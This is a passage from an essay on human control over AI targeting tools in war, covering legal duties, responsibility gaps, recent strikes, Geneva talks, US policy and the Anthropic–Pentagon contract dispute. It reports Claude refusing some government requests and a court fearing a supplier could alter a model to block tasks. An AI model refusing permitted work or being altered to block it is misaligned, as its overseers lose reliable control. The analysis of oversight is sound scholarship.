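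Most of these promises concern who makes the final decision. The American one, which the United Kingdom and France share, also covers actions that inform the decision. But an officer who forwards a software-generated alarm after a ten-second look is also a human in the loop. According to Amoroso and colleagues, nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to detect launches, spot launch preparations, or select responses. A president with ten minutes, one alarm and three options drafted by software could still make a decision that qualifies as human under these statements.

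The promises also cover only nuclear weapons. An automated cyberattack that disabled a rival's warning radar, or a conventional strike recommended by software, could start a war that later became nuclear, even if a person still gave the final nuclear order.

A more demanding promise would be never to launch nuclear weapons on a warning that comes from only one kind of sensor. That would have ruled out retaliation on the satellite alarm of 1983, whatever Petrov had reported. But an enemy could delay retaliation by blinding the second kind of sensor. A state with missile submarines that would survive a first strike could accept that delay more easily than one whose missiles are all on land.

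## Legal judgement and responsibility for the outcome

A promise to keep a human in the loop protects people only if the law sets a standard for that human's decision and someone is held responsible when the decision is wrong. For attacks in wartime, that standard comes mainly from the duties of precaution and proportionality, which apply to people because a program cannot break the law.

### What the law requires of the person who decides

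Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Soldiers under fire from beside a warehouse may only have time to look at it through binoculars, while staff who plan to bomb it next week can order a new satellite picture, question an informant and search a public map. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law of war manual also requires feasible steps to verify targets.

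Software can make this duty more demanding. If a program can compare this week's picture with last year's in a minute, a commander who skips the comparison can hardly claim it was infeasible. Lack of time is also a weak excuse when the commander's own side chose to attack 1,000 targets in a day. In practice, however, software may lead to less checking. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI can produce target lists so long that staff skip verification entirely.

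The protocol requires attackers to presume that a school, a home or anything else normally in civilian use is civilian if doubt remains. It does not define how much doubt triggers this presumption, so no particular score makes a warehouse a lawful target.

Proportionality comes after verification, and courts assess it by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. In the 2003 judgement on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, a UN tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

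This standard concerns what the commander knew, or should have found out, before the attack. If a commander checks the warehouse thoroughly and the bomb kills a family that arrived a minute before impact, the attack may have been lawful. A commander who approves the attack without opening the file has failed in the duty to verify, even if the warehouse turns out to be full of shells. An honest belief in the software's score is not a defence if a reasonable commander would have asked what the score measured.

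### Turning proportionality into a number

No formula defines "excessive", and two reasonable commanders can disagree about the same strike. The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock argues that software therefore cannot make this judgement. She mainly criticises a tool, so far hypothetical, that would indicate to a commander whether an attack is proportionate.

Such a tool would assess an attack by its resemblance to earlier ones, but the law requires commanders to assess each attack in its own circumstances. Destroying a warehouse with 500 shells matters more just before an enemy offensive than during a ceasefire, even if the warehouses look identical. Commanders also reason from past cases, so the objection to the tool is strongest where it lacks the fact that makes the new case different.

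Woodcock also argues that civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Commanders still have to choose, and their choices imply an exchange rate. If a commander accepts two expected civilian deaths to destroy 400 shells but refuses to accept six to destroy 300, the minimum number of shells that would justify one expected death is somewhere between 50 and 200 for that commander. Working this out can expose inconsistent decisions, but it does not show that the rate is right or that it should stay the same over time.

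Her last objection is that a machine has no life to lose and cannot understand what it means to take one. Defenders of the tool could reply that it only has to apply values that people gave it. But those people chose the values before they knew about this warehouse, and the commander who does know about it may never consider whether the values fit this case.

Dorsey sees AI as the next step in a longer move towards relying on numbers. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States and some of its allies have used. It sets a limit on expected civilian deaths, below which officers may approve a strike without asking a higher authority. If the limit is five and the estimate for the warehouse is four, a local commander can approve the attack.

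The limit determines who may decide on a strike but doesn't test whether the strike is proportionate. Four deaths could be excessive for destroying a shed that holds a dozen shells, while six could be lawful for destroying the depot that supplies every enemy gun. Dorsey is concerned that officers will treat any estimate below the limit as acceptable. She also expects anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one hears. If the first estimate is four deaths and someone then notices 40 people camped in the yard, the commander may raise the figure only to ten. She presents anchoring as a risk but cites no test of it on commanders, and a human analyst's estimate could have the same effect.

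The best reply to Dorsey and Woodcock is that armed forces have computed estimates of civilian harm for decades. A commander who knows how far a blast will reach can choose a smaller bomb or strike at another time. Without an estimate, the commander has to guess. Dorsey accepts that decision support can sometimes help protect civilians, and Woodcock objects to a computed verdict rather than to all computed facts.

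How the tool presents the estimate matters, though. "Three expected deaths" could mean that three guards will almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of killing 30 people because a passenger train sometimes stops at the siding. In the second case, the commander could wait for the train to leave, but could not tell this from the single figure. Estimates also leave out some risks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 instruction on estimating collateral damage, for example, does not account for secondary explosions, which may be the main danger to people near an ammunition depot.

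The disagreement is sharpest if following the tool's verdicts would save lives. Suppose doing so led to 20 civilian deaths per 100 strikes, while careful commanders caused 30 for the same military gain. Woodcock argues that such comparisons can't settle the question, because the law requires a certain quality of reasoning as well as good results. The wording of Article 57 supports her, since it addresses people who decide. But the rule exists to protect civilians, and preventing ten deaths per 100 strikes is a strong reason to take the tool's verdicts seriously. An armed force could respect both points by holding a strike after a negative verdict until someone has answered the concerns it raises, and by never treating a positive verdict as sufficient grounds to attack.

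Commanders could also state in words why they judged a strike to be worth the expected deaths. "The estimate was below five" explains only why an officer had the authority to approve it.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly answer for the mistakes of a truly autonomous weapon. His argument runs roughly as follows:

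1. Waging war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon kills people it should not have killed, the candidates are its makers, the commander who sent it and the machine.
3. Blaming the makers is unfair if they warned the buyer that it could make mistakes, or if it has learned to act in ways they could not predict.
4. Blaming the commander is unfair because the commander's orders did not determine whom it attacked.
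5. Blaming the machine makes no sense because nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody is responsible, and using such weapons is wrong.

The premise about the commander can be challenged even for autonomous weapons. A person who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though they did not choose which child. Sparrow could reply that the owner knew what the dog might do, but a commander who has read the makers' warning also knows what the weapon might do. The first premise may also be too strict. If a freak gust of wind blows a properly made shell off course and it kills someone, the death can be nobody's fault, but that does not make artillery immoral.

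With decision support, the fourth premise seems false, because someone approved an attack on this particular warehouse. Whether that person is fairly to blame depends on what they could have known and done. A commander who had a week and never opened the file is to blame for bombing the flour store, but an analyst who had 20 seconds and no access to other evidence is much less to blame. In the analyst's case, responsibility moves to the person who set the pace, and there usually is one.

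A gap in criminal responsibility can still arise when several people each know part of the danger. For example, an engineer may know the model's weakness while the commander knows only its score. Neither may know enough to be guilty of a crime, although together they know enough to stop the attack. Large organisations had this problem before AI, but software adds to it because its faults are hard to see and its users may assume that someone else has checked for them.

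Woodcock also worries that armed forces could come to treat predictable errors as accidents. If a force knows that one in ten of its tool's depot identifications is wrong, an officer who approves a wrong strike may still see it as bad luck, but the person who adopted the tool and ordered 100 strikes could have expected about ten to be wrong.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that someone who could not have prevented the failure takes the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

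One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators believed a valve had closed when it was stuck open, because their control panel indicated only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators made mistakes, but the panel had misled them, and a public account that blames only "operator error" leaves the panel's flaw uncorrected.

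The Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on each name would be easy to blame because their approval was the last human act before a strike. But their check could not reveal that a man only shared a militant's name, and punishing one officer would not give the next any more time.

Sparrow and Elish can both be right about the same strike, because an organisation can blame someone even when nobody deserves it. To test whether the blame is fair, investigators could give 20 comparable officers the same file, time limit and tools. If 18 of them approve the strike on the flour store, the main fault lies in how the force arranged the work. The test would not excuse someone who could have reported that the work was impossible but kept quiet.

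### Operator, commander, state and maker

The law separates several kinds of responsibility that the word "accountable" runs together.

An operator or analyst generally commits a war crime only if they act with intent or, in some courts, recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Carelessness alone is usually a matter for military discipline. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that none of them knew the building was a hospital.

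Relying on software can reduce a person's criminal guilt. An attack is reckless only if the person is aware of the risk, and someone who sincerely believes that a tool has checked the file is not aware of it. People are harder to convict the more fully they trust the tool, although they may still deserve a reprimand or worse if their trust was foolish.

Commanders are responsible for their own orders, including an order to lower a threshold or shorten a review. They can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This second rule does not extend to a program's mistakes, because a program cannot commit a crime. That limit is a reason to look closely at what the commander decided about the program.

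The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of anything. Sparrow's responsibility gap therefore concerns individuals more than states. But state responsibility is hard to enforce, because few courts can make a powerful government pay compensation.

A tool's maker is the hardest party to hold legally responsible. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, ruling that neither the government nor the contractors owed a duty of care to people harmed in combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. A maker can still be morally responsible for hiding a fault or exaggerating a tool's accuracy, and its customers can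 sue it or stop buying from it.

### The strikes in Iraq, February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a base in Jordan killed three Americans. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that AI had helped to find the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, calls her statement the US military's first such public declaration about individual strikes.

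Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed that night, was standing a few metres from a parked car that one of the strikes hit. In January 2025, the Pentagon sent his family a letter of condolence that did not explain how he had died. His brother told Airwars that the family had received no compensation from the US military.

The military's spokesperson first told the journalists that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, then said that the military had no way of knowing whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes. Both statements can be true if the investigation never looked for AI, but in that case its finding is little evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they had not examined the technology used to select targets.

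Even a clear record that AI was used would not establish who was responsible. Perhaps software wrongly identified the car as a threat and an analyst accepted the detection too quickly. Perhaps the car was a lawful target, and the people who estimated civilian harm missed a man standing beside it. Or a commander might have known he was there and judged his death acceptable, although that would fit poorly with the military's statement that it killed him unintentionally. Responsibility would fall on a different person in each case, and the public record does not show which one occurred.

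State responsibility is clearer, because American forces carried out the strike and the Pentagon has acknowledged the death. The Pentagon could have explained the death and paid compensation without knowing which program, if any, had found the car. Finding out whether software made the mistake still matters, because if it did, it may do so again.

### The UN finding on Minab

The fullest legal assessment of a strike in the Iran war comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. In September 2026, the mission concluded on "reasonable grounds" that the Minab strike was a war crime. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission interviewed 73 people for its whole report and examined satellite images, videos and weapon remains, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US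 committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

The mission concluded that the missile had hit the building that US forces had aimed at. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the neighbouring base.

The mission classed the attack as indiscriminate, not as the deliberate killing of children. It found that the United States had been reckless, not merely negligent, in failing to verify the target, because it knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. President Trump had said in June that "nobody did that on purpose", but even if true, that would not answer a charge of recklessness.

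According to the same report, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. American officials had instead described an outdated record that listed the school as military. Both accounts could be true, because the old label could have made it seem plausible that the commander was there. But the people who failed to check would be different in each account.

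Neither the Reuters report nor Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, mentions any finding about AI. The duty to verify and the reported finding of recklessness do not depend on whether software recommended the school as a target. But AI could affect whether individuals are guilty. If senior commanders dismissed warnings that the intelligence was old, as CNN's sources claim, they were aware of a risk. Other staff may have been unaware of it if they believed that Maven had already checked for old data.

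The mission's findings are not binding, and American officials did not respond to its requests for information and a meeting. The State Department later rejected the report, citing the US withdrawal from the Human Rights Council over what it called anti-American and antisemitic rhetoric. This objection does not address the evidence. The Pentagon could challenge the finding of recklessness more effectively by publishing what its staff knew and checked before the strike.

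### The records an investigator would need

The cases in Iraq and Minab suggest six kinds of record.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| One strike number used in the targeting software, the mission report and any inquiry into civilian harm | Whether AI had a part in this strike |
| The software's version, settings and output for the target, and who changed any setting | Whether the tool made a mistake or applied a threshold that a person had chosen |
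| The documents each reviewer opened, and the warnings they saw or dismissed | Who knew of a risk or could have discovered it |
| The commander's reasons and the estimate of harm, dated before the attack | Whether anyone weighed the harm against the advantage |
| Orders about the number of targets, staffing and review times | Whether reviewers had a fair chance to find the mistake |
| The maker's test results and the faults it disclosed | Whether the maker hid a weakness or the force ignored one |

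The shared strike number is the simplest and would have been enough to answer the first question in al-Rawi's case. Software can store most of the other information automatically, but commanders would need about 33 hours to write reasons for 1,000 targets, at two minutes each. That is a modest amount of time for 1,000 decisions to use lethal force. Commanders have to write the reasons themselves because reasons drafted by a language model don't show what the commander thought.

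Detailed logs could also make Elish's problem worse. A log might record the exact second an analyst clicked "approve" but contain no trace of the general who demanded more targets by telephone. An inquiry that relied on the log would identify only the analyst. Armed forces therefore need to record orders about pace and staffing as carefully as individual clicks.

Much of this material would be secret, and publishing all of it would teach an enemy how to hide. Investigators with security clearance from outside the command that ordered the strike could read it. The force should preserve the records automatically, so that nobody involved in the strike can choose what to keep. If the record of a required check is missing, investigators could presume that nobody made the check unless the force can show otherwise. This would give commanders a reason to keep the records.

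## Rules on human control in law, policy and contracts

Few existing rules require an armed force to keep such records for software that only recommends a target. Governments have written most of their rules on military AI for weapons that select and attack targets themselves. A rule can therefore tightly restrict a missile without limiting the program that recommended its target.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover software that only advises? |
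|---|---|---|
| The law of war | All sides in a conflict | Yes, through the duties of the people who use it |
| The Geneva experts' text, 2026 | Nobody yet | No |
| The US-led political declaration, 2023 | Nobody in law | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | The Defense Department | Mostly not |
| The British ministry's AI policy, 2024 | The Ministry of Defence | Yes |
| The two limits Anthropic sought, 2026 | A customer that accepts them | Only for mass surveillance |
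| OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, 2026 | The two parties | In part |

### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, which have used it to restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (mandate reprinted in United Nations, 2025). The experts were to draft the parts of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

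They adopted their text on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The text describes the weapons it covers, affirms that the law of war applies to them, and requires human judgement and control. It also contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and to keep people responsible.

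*Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's draft of December 2025, covered a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, so software that only advises still falls outside the talks. For example, a program that ranks warehouses for a commander does not engage a target, even if the commander takes only 20 seconds to approve each attack.

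The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for a treaty but wanted two additions, set out in its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and fears that police forces and armed groups would also acquire them. The second would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An object that is military only through its use, such as a bus carrying troops, can become civilian again.

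The second addition would bar autonomous weapons from attacking the warehouse, because a warehouse is a military target only while it serves the enemy's forces. This is the best protection for such buildings under discussion in Geneva, but it would not cover the programs that now recommend them to commanders as targets, although the danger that the shells inside have been replaced by flour is the same.

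The ICRC also urged states to keep the draft's detailed measures on how people exercise control. After the adoption, Panama complained that the text lacked practical guidance on this, and Austria said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. But the chair and Italy described the text as containing such measures, so some of the guidance probably survived. Türkiye said for the record that it understood the references to control and judgement as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control. If enough states read the text that way, it will add little to the duties commanders already have.

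### A treaty or more talks

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It considers human control important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war.

The United States praised the experts' text and asked for several more years of work. It wanted the experts to explain how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. Because technology and military practice change quickly, it also proposed that states voluntarily share how they meet their obligations.

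Austria replied, in effect, that more discussion would not settle what the experts had failed to settle. It wanted common rules because a different interpretation in each country could undermine the law. Austria's argument about control seems stronger, because if each state may decide what form control takes, a state can call almost any arrangement control, and other states have no agreed standard by which to object. The American point about modified weapons is still valid, since a weapon that passed its review may behave differently after an update.

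Support for a treaty grew during the autumn. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. According to the ICRC's statement in A News, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument.

Before the review conference in November, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of this. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and any one of them could block a decision because the convention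 works by consensus.

The states reached a compromise early on 21 November. They agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Their 2023 mandate asked only for elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

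Even a binding treaty in 2028 would barely affect the Maven Smart System if the treaty covered only weapons that engage targets by themselves. It might even make decision support more attractive to armed forces, because adding a human approver could take a system outside the treaty.

### Broader texts on military AI

Some international texts do apply to decision support. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI generally. It asks states to train people who use AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and resist automation bias. This addresses the problem of hurried approval more directly than anything in the Geneva drafts, but the declaration has no legal force and does not define adequate training.

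In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. This supports the view that a commander's duty to verify a target is the same when software proposes the target. States already had that duty before the resolution.

A series of summits has produced further declarations. In February 2026, about a third of the countries attending the latest summit, in Spain, endorsed a declaration on governing military AI. The United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which adds that strained relations between Washington and its European allies made other countries hesitant to sign. The United States has used decision support on a very large scale in Iran, and a declaration it has not endorsed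 does not slow its targeting.

These broader texts cover more than the Geneva text partly because they are less demanding. For example, a state can endorse a principle of human responsibility without changing how many seconds its analysts spend on each file.

### US Directive 3000.09

The American directive on autonomy in weapons has more practical force, because it requires named officials to approve certain weapons. It binds the Defense Department's organisations, including the armed services and combatant commands, but not the CIA or foreign forces that buy American weapons. Because it is a department policy rather than a law, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

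Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for ammunition depots and attacks them without further approval. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve it. Before the Army can field the drone, the first two officials and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

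The drone must also pass tests in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. It has to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions from an operator. If its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, testers must check it again.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not normally need the senior review, because an operator selects their targets. Some human-supervised defences, such as those protecting ships and bases from missiles, are also exempt. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, or autonomous systems that are not weapons.

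A targeting platform such as Maven therefore falls largely outside the directive. Maven proposes a warehouse as a target, a person selects it, and a missile flies there. The missile is a semi-autonomous weapon, which must allow appropriate human judgement but needs no senior review. The platform is not a weapon. The directive therefore requires senior officials to approve a drone that finds and attacks one depot by itself, but not software that proposes 1,000 depots to hurried staff. If the department connected Maven to a launcher and removed the approval step, the combination would be an autonomous weapon system and would need senior review.

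Congress has added reporting duties through its annual defence acts. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. These provisions help Congress track autonomous weapons, but none requires a report on software that recommends targets.

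The 2023 version of the directive was still the department's policy in September 2026, when Military Times described it in reporting on a congressional hearing. The directive does not conflict with the Pentagon's 2026 "AI-first" strategy, because much of the work the strategy would redesign is planning and intelligence, which the directive does not cover. The department can therefore keep its rule on weapons and still reduce the human work that goes into choosing a target.

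### A British comparison

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to AI across the ministry and the armed forces, so it covers targeting tools. Project teams must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers are responsible for how their organisations use AI.

This closes the main gap in the American directive, but only in how projects manage risk. An analyst who has 20 seconds to review a file would gain little unless the risk assessment led to a rule about time or evidence. The policy is also an internal instruction that the ministry can rewrite. Britain has been cautious about binding rules in international talks. It did not join the 42 states that declared the Geneva draft ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

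### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The directive does not regulate most decision support, so a contract with the supplier can be one of the few sources of specific limits. In its 2026 strategy, the Pentagon sought to remove such limits by telling officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services.

Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified work before the dispute. The company developed a version called Claude Gov for national security tasks, and the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic still prohibited mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without people,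 and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened privacy.

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses of Claude, and the company refused. President Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and in March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. The label, which normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported in March that the removal was to take six months. The military continued to use Claude in the Iran war.

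OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the military may use its models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or make other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules.

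These conditions depend on what the law and the Pentagon already require. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which the US government has distinguished from manual control of a weapon. The first condition may therefore rule out little that Pentagon policy permits. OpenAI's other safeguard is to run the models only in the cloud, not on weapons. This makes it harder to put a model inside a drone that has lost its connection, but a model can still rank warehouses from the cloud. The second condition does cover decision support, but a person could apparently satisfy it by approving every recommendation unread.

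Anthropic challenged both designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of them, based on a law about adversaries who might sabotage government systems, was unlawful. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech by trying to make a public example of the company.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent tasks the department considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also reports that the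 judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held them to be irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate".

The court accepted a risk that was partly about the future. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. But the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited Claude's earlier refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

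On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is little evidence for a forecast.

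Based on the latest public steps, at the start of December 2026 the surviving designation still keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts, but not out of the federal government as a whole. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 20 November that the department does not use Claude for "war activities". He added that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That ban would be much wider than the two limits in dispute, and it is hard to reconcile with Claude's reported work in Maven. Either the terms contain more restrictions than those two, or Michael described them loosely.

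### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The Pentagon argues that a private firm should not hold a veto over lawful operations, because voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. If a model refuses a request halfway through planning an attack on a missile launcher, the launcher may fire again before anyone finds another tool. If five suppliers each set their own limits, staff would have to remember what each program may be used for.

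This argument is strong against limits that are hidden, vague or open to change after the military depends on a product. It is much weaker against a limit the supplier states before signing, because the government can decline the contract and buy from someone else. A refusal to sell becomes something like a veto only when the buyer has no good substitute. The Pentagon had some reason to worry about this, since Claude was already part of Maven and replacing it took time. But that is a better reason to want another supplier than to bar contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

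The effect of the demand for "all lawful uses" also depends on who decides what is lawful. American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can revise its own directive on them. A supplier that accepts the phrase therefore agrees in advance to any lawful use that the Pentagon's future policy allows.

On weapons, Anthropic argues that a maker may refuse uses for which its product is unreliable. A crane builder can refuse to certify a ten-tonne crane for 20 tonnes, even if no law forbids the lift, because the builder has seen the crane fail in tests that the customer has not seen. Similarly, a model's developer may know of faults that a commander would discover only after a strike.

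The Pentagon can reply that it has its own testers and knows more about war than a software company does. A model might also make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier in some situations, and a permanent ban would rule it out even there. These are reasons to tie the limit to evidence. A contract could lift the ban for a particular use once independent testers found that the model met an agreed standard. It could also require the maker to give notice before any update that changed what the model refuses. The commander would then know what to expect from the model, and the maker would not have to vouch for a use it considers unsafe.

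Concerns about reliability cannot justify the limit on surveillance, because a perfectly accurate system for watching millions of Americans would threaten their privacy more than an inaccurate one. Anthropic's objection to such surveillance is a political judgement, on which its engineers have no special authority, but a company may still refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong.

The reliability argument also supports a broader limit than the one Anthropic drew from it. If a model cannot be trusted to choose targets alone, people need to check the targets it helps to choose, but the ban on fully autonomous weapons did not require that check. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, an officer could still have approved Maven's recommendations in seconds, so the dispute did not concern most of the military's uses of Claude.

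### Rules for software that advises

Proposals for decision support mostly concern review time, independent evidence, logs and testing. Each faces a serious objection.

A rule could set a minimum review time by requiring at least ten minutes of human attention for every target. One objection is that a reviewer could spend the required time without thinking about the target. Any fixed minimum would also be dangerous for a crew under missile attack.

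A limit on the number of targets per reviewer would be harder to evade. If each reviewer may spend six hours a day on files, at ten minutes each, the limit is 36 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 targets reviewed a day would then need 28 reviewers, and could not have ten reviewers work faster instead. The limit would not show that reviewers had thought about each target, so planted errors would still be needed to test them. The exception for emergencies should cover only attacks already under way. If it covered every target that might move, commanders could use it for most of a campaign.

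Independent verification would require someone to confirm the key facts before a strike, using evidence that had not passed through the same software. For the warehouse, that could be a freight record or a new report from an informant. But behind enemy lines a second source may not exist, and asking an informant to go back could get him killed. If the warehouse really is a depot, it keeps supplying the guns while staff look for a second source.

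A workable rule could let a more senior officer approve a strike based on one source, with a written statement that no second source was available. The force would then count these exceptions so that its leaders knew how often strikes went ahead without a second source.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the September hearing that complex AI systems can make it hard to reconstruct how they produced a recommendation. Small changes in the inputs can also produce very different results. A complete log may therefore show that the software recommended the warehouse without showing why.

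If the force kept the exact version of the software and the data it received, investigators could still find out which facts affected the recommendation, even if nobody could explain the calculation. They could run the software again without the truck count to see whether the score fell, then add the aid worker's note about flour. They would need to repeat each run to account for random variation. Outsiders would also need some access to the results. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the hearing that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers rather than from governments.

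**Testing.** Anna Mysyshyn proposed at the same hearing that tests cover bias, reliability and the protection of civilians under realistic time pressure, and check whether operators can interrupt the system. However, a test shows only how one version of a tool performed on one set of cases. The results may no longer hold if the enemy starts disguising depots as flour stores or the maker updates the model.

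Testing for rare errors also takes many cases. If a tool makes no serious mistakes on 300 representative files, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 files without a serious mistake. If the test includes human reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each file, it would take 1,000 hours of review. A force could not repeat that after every small update. It could run a shorter test each time, keep the old version available, and repeat the full test after major changes or when field reports suggest that the enemy has adapted.

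In the United States, Congress could give rules on human control legal force by extending the senior review for autonomous weapons to software that nominates or ranks targets. Limiting the review to tools that propose particular people or places for attack would spare officials from reviewing most maps and spreadsheets, but it would also give suppliers a reason to describe a ranked list of targets as a search result.
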